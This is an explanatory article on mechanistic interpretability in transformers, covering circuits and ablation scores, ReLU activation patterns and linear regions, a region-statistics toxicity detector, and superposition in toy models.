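# Do language model behaviours run through identifiable circuits or distributed computation?

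## What it means for a behaviour to have its own route

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. They acquire their abilities in training, so no programmer writes the part that makes a verb agree with its subject. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the trained network to work out how it does such things, and they disagree about where to look. A behaviour, meaning a regularity in a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs, might run through a few parts that researchers can identify and that stay the same from one input to the next. Or thousands of parts might each contribute a little, so that no small group of them accounts for the behaviour. A behaviour that runs through a few parts would be much easier to remove from a model or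 to detect as it happens.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. From there every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. There is one stream per token, and after layer $i$ it holds

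$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The stream does no processing of its own. It carries the output of earlier layers to later ones, and at the top a final matrix converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier the model makes it as the next token.

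Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes weights over the tokens so far, uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors from those tokens' streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

An MLP layer works on one token at a time, and its units are neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed output vector back into the stream. In older models the activation came from one comparison: how far does the stream point along the neuron's input vector? Current models mostly use a gated form, SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from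 Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it out for a single neuron, which adds to the stream

$$\big[\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\big]\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the stream after rescaling, and the bracket is the activation. Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so it leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron fires much, and the other factor supplies size and sign. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose gate responds to "a verb comes next" and whose other two vectors both stand for the word *review*. When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing leaning towards or away from *review*, so it can push in opposite directions in different contexts. Gated units have largely replaced the older kinds, according to *Prox* (2026),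 and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU.

Before counting parts, a researcher has to choose a basis, which is the set of units to count. Neurons are a natural choice because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call such a basis privileged. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status, because one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's outputs.

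Neurons and attention heads are natural units, but they are often hard to interpret. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who looked for the meaning of single neurons kept finding polysemantic ones, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Attention heads had the same problem. The residual stream also has limited room. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers therefore count learned features instead, which they get from a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

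### Switching parts off

Subject-verb agreement is a standard test behaviour. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does", not "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many such sentences.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the network, consisting of components and the connections between them, that researchers propose is responsible for the behaviour. To test the proposal, they ablate a component by replacing its activation with another value, then measure the logit difference. The result depends on the replacement value, for which there are three common choices.

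Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is simple but somewhat arbitrary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) observe that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt computation unrelated to the behaviour. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers zero a principled choice only for units that are normally zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

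Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This removes information that varies across those texts but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name appears twice. Averaging over those same sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

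Patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a nearly identical input, such as "The athletes that the managers like", which calls for the opposite verb form. This isolates the one thing that differs between the two inputs, but it misses anything they share. A component can be essential to the task and still have the same activation on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the researchers got good scores much more easily with patching, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying and preferred mean ablation.

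### Two scores for a circuit

With an ablation chosen, one can run the circuit without the rest of the model, or the rest of the model without the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turn these two runs into scores. Write $m(M)$ for the average logit difference of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the same with every component ablated, $m(C)$ with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ with the circuit itself ablated. Then

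$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The subtraction is there because a fully ablated model may still lean towards one answer, and the circuit deserves no credit for that.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and the fully ablated model's is 0.5, which leaves a gap of 3.5 to explain. The circuit alone gives 3.65, so its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.9. The model without the circuit gives 0.85, so the circuit's completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1. Despite the name, a *low* completeness score is good, because it means little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

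Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. A circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 3.48. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name. A circuit without them can outperform the whole model, which is a reason to treat a score far above 1 as a failure to match the model.

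### Why necessary and sufficient come apart

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. In the worked example the circuit does well on both. It need not. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the possibilities by how parts combine, borrowing the names of logic gates. Take two parts, A and B, that between them produce the whole behaviour, and propose A alone as the circuit:

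| How A and B combine | Faithfulness of A | Completeness score of A |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| AND: both must work | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR case, A is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would report a perfect circuit and miss half the mechanism. In the AND case, A is necessary but far from sufficient. When contributions simply add, the two scores sum to 1, as in the worked example. A sum well above 1 suggests redundancy.

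Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary", and identified three heads, the Name Movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name had started doing so. The researchers suspected that this backup came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test the idea.

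Mueller traces the difficulty to a philosophical assumption behind ablation, that an effect would not have happened without its cause. If two components are each enough to produce a behaviour, removing either one leaves the behaviour intact, so a search that removes one component at a time misses both. A component whose removal changes nothing may therefore be irrelevant, have a backup, or be one of many contributors whose individual effects are too small to notice. Only ablating groups of components can distinguish these cases, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

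One partial way around this is to run the test in both directions, as Chen and colleagues do. Damaging parts of a working run exposes all of an AND or ADDER gate but at most part of an OR gate. Repairing parts of a corrupted run exposes all of an OR or ADDER gate but at most part of an AND gate. In GPT-2 small's name task, the OR gates they recovered almost always joined parts with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

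Wang and colleagues used a stricter notion of completeness than the score above. They required the circuit and the full model to still behave alike after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. Their own circuit, which reached 87% of the model's performance, seemed complete when they removed random subsets. But when they searched for damaging subsets, they found a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

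To claim that a circuit is *the* route for a behaviour, researchers need to show that it is complete as well as faithful. Many different circuits may reach a given faithfulness, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes, but one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

### Four questions instead of one

The terms "local" and "distributed" are decades older than transformers. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local if one computing element stands for each entity, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element helps to represent many entities. Paul Smolensky wrote a chapter in the same collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such networks. Arora and colleagues credit him with the point that high-level concepts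 need not correspond to single neurons.

The definition of "distributed" contains two separate claims, many elements per entity and many entities per element, and writers have not always meant both. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* notes that different researchers use the word in different ways. A behaviour complicates matters further, because it covers many inputs and the network may not handle them all alike. It is better to ask four things:

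- Count: how many parts does the model need on one input?
- Recurrence: do the same parts do the work on other inputs that show the behaviour?
- Exclusivity: do those parts serve only this behaviour, or others too?
- Readability: can a person say what the parts do?

Finding a small circuit for each prompt is not enough to show that a behaviour has its own route. For one prompt in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a model designed to have sparse neurons, 11 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2 under zero ablation. The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and 14 of them reached 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. The circuits would be just as small if every prompt used a different dozen neurons, and Arora and colleagues use a definition of a circuit that explicitly lets its parts change from input to input.

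A behaviour with a single name can run through partly different circuits on different inputs. Marks and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small research model. The circuit for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb ("the athlete that the managers like") overlapped heavily with the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase there ("the secretaries near the cars"), but less with the circuit for plain sentences such as "The parents are". Whether agreement has one route or several therefore depends on which sentences are in the test set.

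The strictest requirement in the phrase "its own route" is that no other behaviour uses that route. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by promoting B after A if B followed A earlier. Wang and colleagues found these heads doing a different job in the name circuit, signalling where the repeated name first appeared. Deleting them to stop the model naming the right person would therefore also damage its copying. Hinton and colleagues summed up a possible middle position as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that separate modules do different kinds of work, but the work inside each module is spread out.

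The number of components in a mechanism does not determine how easy it is to understand. A circuit of only 11 neurons can be hard to understand if the neurons are polysemantic. Conversely, suppose a thousand neurons each respond to a plural subject and each add 0.0035 to the logit difference. Together they produce the whole gap of 3.5 in the earlier example, and no small subset of them is faithful, but one sentence can describe the whole mechanism.

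Something less trivial happened in a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a case in which the network found a method, based on the Fourier transform, that researchers understood only in retrospect. The method treats each number as an angle and adds angles with the school identity

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

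at several frequencies $\omega$. Each candidate answer $c$ then receives a logit built from terms of the form $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. The waves all peak together at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. No single neuron holds the sum. The pieces lie across many of them, and the algorithm becomes legible only to someone who looks at the waves instead of the neurons.

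## Linear regions: does the set of active neurons identify a behaviour?

If a behaviour has its own route through a network, the most literal record of that route is the list of neurons that are on. This list has an exact mathematical meaning in networks built from a common kind of neuron called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The neuron is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is a string with one digit per neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. The network applies the same linear function to all inputs with the same pattern. If those inputs also showed the same behaviour, a monitor could detect the behaviour by looking for the pattern.

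### Why a fixed pattern makes the network linear

Take a plain stack of layers without attention. Layer $l$ multiplies the previous layer's output $h_{l-1}$ by a weight matrix $W_l$, adds a bias vector $b_l$ and applies ReLU to each entry. For any particular input, ReLU multiplies each entry by either 1 or 0. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore replace it with a diagonal matrix $D_l$ that has the layer's pattern along its diagonal:

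$$h_l = \text{ReLU}(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l) = D_l (W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives, for two hidden layers and an output layer,

$$y = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x + \big(W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3\big)$$

The $D$ matrices depend on $x$, and all of the network's nonlinearity comes from that dependence. If the pattern is fixed, the product in front of $x$ is a constant matrix and the bracket is a constant vector, so the network is an affine function of $x$ (a linear function plus a constant), which most of this literature just calls linear. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, use the same algebra to define a linear region as the set of inputs that share a pattern.

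Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary. A later neuron's boundary is also flat as long as the pattern of active neurons in earlier layers stays fixed, but it bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. Each region is therefore a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that generalizes a polygon to many dimensions, and it may extend to infinity.

### A network with seven regions

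Three neurons and two inputs are enough to see this:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$$

The boundaries $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ cut the plane into 7 regions, one fewer than the $2^3 = 8$ conceivable on/off patterns of three neurons. The missing pattern is (0,0,1), because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1.

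| Pattern $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | $0$ |
| (1,0,0) | $x_1$ |
| (0,1,0) | $x_2$ |
| (1,1,0) | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| (1,0,1) | $2 - x_1 - 2x_2$ |
| (0,1,1) | $2 - 2x_1 - x_2$ |
| (1,1,1) | $2 - x_1 - x_2$ |

The matrix formula gives the same results. With the third neuron off,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

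so $y = x_1 + x_2$. Change the last diagonal entry to 1 and the product becomes $(-1, -1)$, while the third neuron's bias now contributes $(-2)(-1) = 2$. The input (0.2, 0.3) gives 0.5 and the input (0.9, 0.8) gives 0.3. At the corners of the unit square this network computes "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", which no single linear function can do. It manages this because the third neuron turns a rising function into a falling one.

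The pattern can also change when the function does not. If we add a fourth neuron, $h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with an output weight of zero, its boundary cuts three of the seven regions in two. There are now ten patterns, but $y$ is unchanged at every input. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions, on which the pattern is constant, from linear regions, on which the function is linear. They prove that there are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions, though the two counts are close for typical weights.

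### How many regions a trained network has

For a single layer of $m$ neurons reading $n$ inputs, with boundaries in general position, the count is a classical result:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

With $m = 3$ and $n = 2$, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If $m$ is much larger than $n$, it is roughly $m^n/n!$.

In the 2010s researchers counted regions to find out what depth adds to a network. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that $L$ layers of $n$ neurons reading $n_0$ inputs can produce a number of regions that grows at least as fast as

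$$\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{(L-1)n_0} n^{n_0}$$

This number grows exponentially with depth, whereas it grows only polynomially if the same neurons are all in one layer. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, it comes to tens of millions of regions.

That describes the best possible choice of weights, which training does not come close to finding. Hanin and Rolnick showed that with random starting weights, the average number of regions hardly depends on depth. Their estimate for 96 neurons and two inputs is $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$, whether the neurons are in one layer or three. They then trained the three-layer version to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose only by a small constant factor. To create many regions, a neuron has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes very large or very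 well coordinated gradients.

"Surprisingly few" regions can still be a very large number, because the number of inputs is the exponent in the count. The same 96 neurons with ten inputs would have more than ten trillion regions, and the residual stream of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### How often two inputs share a pattern

To serve as an internal signature, a pattern of active neurons has to recur when the behaviour does. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that training data occupied in several small networks. With one input variable, 1,600 training points occupied 64 regions, and with two variables, the same number of points occupied 530. In a network trained on credit records with 35 variables, roughly 7,900 records occupied 7,423 regions, and 98.2% of those regions held either a single record or records with only one outcome. Since a region with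 a single record can contain only one outcome, the 98.2% figure does not by itself show that regions are signatures of outcomes.

Image classifiers behave the same way. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found that fewer than 1% of images shared a region with another image, even in simple networks.

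*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) counts the distinct patterns of active neurons in a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained on strings of three kinds of bracket. At each position, the model had to give the current symbol, the number of brackets still open (up to 8) and whether the string had been valid so far. Its MLP layers used ReLU, so they have exact linear regions. Over 220,738 samples, the 256 neurons of the first MLP layer produced 67,313 distinct patterns, and those of the second produced 145,834. This is about 3.3 samples per pattern in the first layer and 1.5 in the second, so only the second layer comes close to a separate pattern for every input. There are fewer than 200 possible combinations of correct answers, so most differences between patterns don't correspond to any difference in the correct answers.

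McCann concludes that the layers implement "a distributed quantisation, not a sparse comb of single-neuron features". The counts alone do not establish this. If ten neurons computed the bracket depth and the other 246 responded to incidental details of the string, there would still be a huge number of patterns, and ablating the 246 would not harm the depth answer. McCann counts all 256 neurons as in use based on the size of their weights. But in the same model, ablating two attention heads with weights comparable to those of the working heads had almost no effect.

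### Grouping similar patterns

Exact patterns are too specific, but similar patterns might be informative. Neighbouring regions differ only in whether a single neuron is active, so unless that neuron has unusually large weights, the linear functions on either side of the boundary are nearly the same. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using groups of nearby regions, instead of neurons or directions, as the basic unit of meaning. They measured closeness by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose state differs between two patterns.

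They recorded patterns for individual tokens in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small and clustered them by distance. Some clusters had recognisable meanings. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. So the patterns retain a good deal of meaning even though they record only whether each activation is above or below threshold, not its size.

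The patterns may not have added anything, since clustering the full activations also gave meaningful groups. The single directions that Black and colleagues examined in layer 4 were also largely consistent in meaning across all the layer's regions. If features are directions, as the theory of superposition assumes, an analyst may be able to ignore region boundaries most of the time.

The boundaries have some relation to meaning. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Black and colleagues counted how many neurons switched on or off between the activations for two images, then divided by the distance between those activations. Switches were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The gap was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. They also expected scaling up an activation vector to change the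 predicted class where boundaries were dense, but the results were mixed. Boundaries were dense between the vector and the origin, whereas scaling the vector up often changed the class in places with few boundaries. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth its extra complexity.

One can also group the linear functions instead of the patterns. Sattelberg and colleagues computed the function that each network applied to each MNIST training image, sorted these functions into clusters, and then classified test images using only the average function of the nearest cluster. An Inception network originally classified 9,908 of 10,000 test images correctly. With one cluster per digit, the method got 974 right, no better than guessing, but with ten per digit it got 9,660. Although nearly every image had its own region, a hundred functions were enough to classify most test images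 correctly. The method worked less well for a ResNet, another image classifier, which fell from 9,892 to 8,166 with ten clusters per digit. Finding the nearest cluster for a new image also requires running the original network and computing its function for that image, so the clusters summarise what the network does but cannot replace it.

In language models, the boundaries that matter for outputs may be much further apart than the boundaries between patterns of active neurons. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the residual stream vectors after the first layer for two prompts, moved from one to the other in 50 small steps, and measured how far the model's final activations shifted. The output barely moved, then jumped, then settled again when the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the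 same sentence with "in" as the last word instead of "very". It changed steadily when the prompts had similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust". Janiak and colleagues read the jump as a boundary between two large stable regions, and the steady change as a sign that there was no boundary between the prompts. The jumps became sharper over training and in larger models, across the OLMo and Qwen2 families.

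Their comparison with polytopes is indirect, because they expect many neurons to switch along such a path but did not count the switches. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models. If the comparison holds up, a change in which neurons are active usually has little effect on the output.

### Detecting toxic text from region statistics

A detector does not need to recognise any particular region. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, reduced each layer to seven summary numbers and trained a simple classifier on those. They used Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have gated neurons, and counted a neuron as on when its gate input $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ was positive. For each token they computed two quantities:

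- the fraction of the layer's neurons that are on
- the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest value of $|w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x| \,/\, \lVert w_{\text{gate}} \rVert$ over the layer's neurons

The seven numbers are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the first quantity over all tokens in the text, and the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the second. With 32 layers, each text has 224 numbers, whatever its length.

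For toxic examples, they used abusive Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset, plus 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, each with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position. For clean examples, they used the same passages without the insertion, plus ordinary questions and harmless Jigsaw comments. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. A linear classifier reached 99.18% with Llama2-7B and 98.45% with Mistral-7B, while the best of six existing toxicity classifiers reached 82.08%. A random forest using only the first three layers of Llama2-7B still reached about 95%.

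In an appendix, Balestriero and colleagues report much lower scores, 89.80% and 88.14% for linear classifiers, on a version of the task that counts the harmless Jigsaw comments as clean. They describe the headline dataset in the main text as including those comments too, so the reason for the drop is unclear. One possible explanation is that the classifier partly recognises where a text comes from. The same 224 numbers could be used to identify the source of a text, such as code from GitHub or questions from a particular dataset, with an AUC above 99% in most cases. The classifier might also respond to the way an inserted sentence interrupts the passage around it. Inserting harmless sentences into the clean passages would test this.

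Differences in source cannot explain all of the method's success, because it also worked within Jigsaw, where all the texts are Wikipedia comments. Boosted decision trees using the same features reached 99.88% on Jigsaw's official test set, compared with 98.85% for the best entry in the original competition. With a linear classifier and a tenth of the labels, Balestriero and colleagues got an average of 86.30%.

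At best, then, toxic text shifts how many gates are open and how close tokens lie to a boundary. These shifts are statistical patterns across whole layers and don't identify a specific set of neurons. They also reflect the text the model reads. A model could read an insult and answer politely, so detecting the insult is a different task from detecting a toxic reply.

### Smooth activations and attention

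Applied to Llama2 or Mistral, "region" is already a loose term. Their gates use Swish, also known as SiLU, which bends smoothly around zero, so there is no exact point at which a neuron switches. Balestriero and colleagues treat such a gate as a ReLU with a probabilistic boundary and describe the resulting piecewise linear formula as exact. That overlooks the other half of a gated neuron. Even with a perfectly sharp gate, an open neuron would output

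$$(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

which is a product of two linear functions of $x$ and therefore quadratic. The sign of the gate is still a perfectly good thing to measure, but inputs with the same signs no longer share a linear function.

Attention is another obstacle to dividing a transformer into linear regions. Its weights come from a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1, and they change with every small change in the input. They then multiply vectors that also depend on the input. McCann's exact regions cover each MLP layer separately, not the whole transformer.

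We can still write a modern model as a linear map for one input at a time. Golden does this in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* and reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The method writes each nonlinear step as an input-dependent matrix times the input, then freezes the matrix. For example, writing $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and freezing the first factor at 3 gives $3x$, which is exact at $x = 3$ but gives 12 instead of 16 at $x = 4$. The frozen map is guaranteed to match the model only at the input where it was frozen, whereas the linear map for a ReLU region holds for every input in that region.

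### Same region, different causes

Even where regions are exact, you cannot tell from a shared pattern which neurons produced the output. In the three-neuron network, the inputs (0.40, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.40) both have pattern (1,1,0), and both give $y = 0.41$. Setting $h_1$ to zero reduces the first output to 0.01 but the second only to 0.40. The first output depended almost entirely on $h_1$ and the second on $h_2$, although the pattern, the linear function and the output were the same. A pattern shows that a neuron was on, but not how strongly it fired or how much the output depended on it, which an ablation measures.

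## Superposition: how features share neurons, in theory and in small networks

Ablating a neuron shows how much an output depends on it, but the result is hard to interpret if the neuron has several unrelated functions. The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why a neuron would have more than one. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. If a network has more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap and each neuron helps represent many features.

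Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions. But if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

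Overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Sparsity limits this interference. Most features are inactive on most tokens (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example), so two overlapping features are rarely active together.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for one feature. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$. The network stores three feature values $x$ as two numbers, $h = Wx$, and reads them back with $\text{ReLU}(W^T h)$. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so

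$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Features $x$ | $W^T W x$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly because ReLU removes the negative interference. It recovers two equally active features at half strength. A weak feature disappears next to a strong one, and three active features cancel out.

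Whether this arrangement helps depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected squared error of the triangle is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing $p$ for the third has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. Compared with that, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller at $p = 0.01$, equal at $p = 1/3$, and more than twice as large at $p = 0.5$.

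### What training finds

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training would produce such arrangements. They used the same set-up with a learned matrix $W$ and a bias $b$: $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$. Each artificial feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained the network to reproduce its input, weighting each feature's squared error by an assigned importance $I_i$. For comparison, they also trained a version without the ReLU.

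How the network stored five features of varying importance in two dimensions depended on how often the features were inactive. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When features were inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The version without a ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Given 20 features and five dimensions, it always kept the five most important.

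The reason is visible in the loss, which for the linear version behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. A ReLU makes negative overlaps free when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can remove small positive overlaps as well. As sparsity increases, inputs with one active feature dominate the inputs that have any, so packing in more features pays off.

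With two features and one dimension, a network can represent either feature alone or store both in opposite directions. As Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, the best option changed abruptly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a similar all-or-nothing pattern with 1,000 features. Most directions had a length near 1 or near 0, and the features represented were the more frequent ones. Changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the amount of superposition.

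These experiments show that superposition can occur, and when it helps. They show much less about language models, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy network is given a list of features, and its only task is to reproduce that list. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the model's features may not be directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that made the model perform a different task at each of four lengths. If a direction stood for one feature, lengthening the vector should only have strengthened that feature. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model well towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated task.

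### Computing is harder than storing

The toy network's hidden layer has no nonlinear step, so it is more like the residual stream than like the neurons of an MLP. A network also has to combine features, and the limits on combining them are much tighter than the limits on storing them.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called universal AND. The input is $m$ on/off features, only a few of them on at once, and the network must work out for every pair whether both are on. One neuron per pair is enough, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if both features are on, but 1,000 features would then need 499,500 neurons.

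Their more efficient construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. A neuron connected to features 1, 2 and 7 computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_7 - 1)$, so it fires for the pair (1, 2) but also for (1, 7). To test for the pair (1, 2), the construction averages all the neurons connected to both features. Suppose there are 50 of these, and only one is also connected to feature 7. If only features 1 and 2 are on, the average is 1. If only 1 and 7 are on, it is 0.02, which is close enough to 0.

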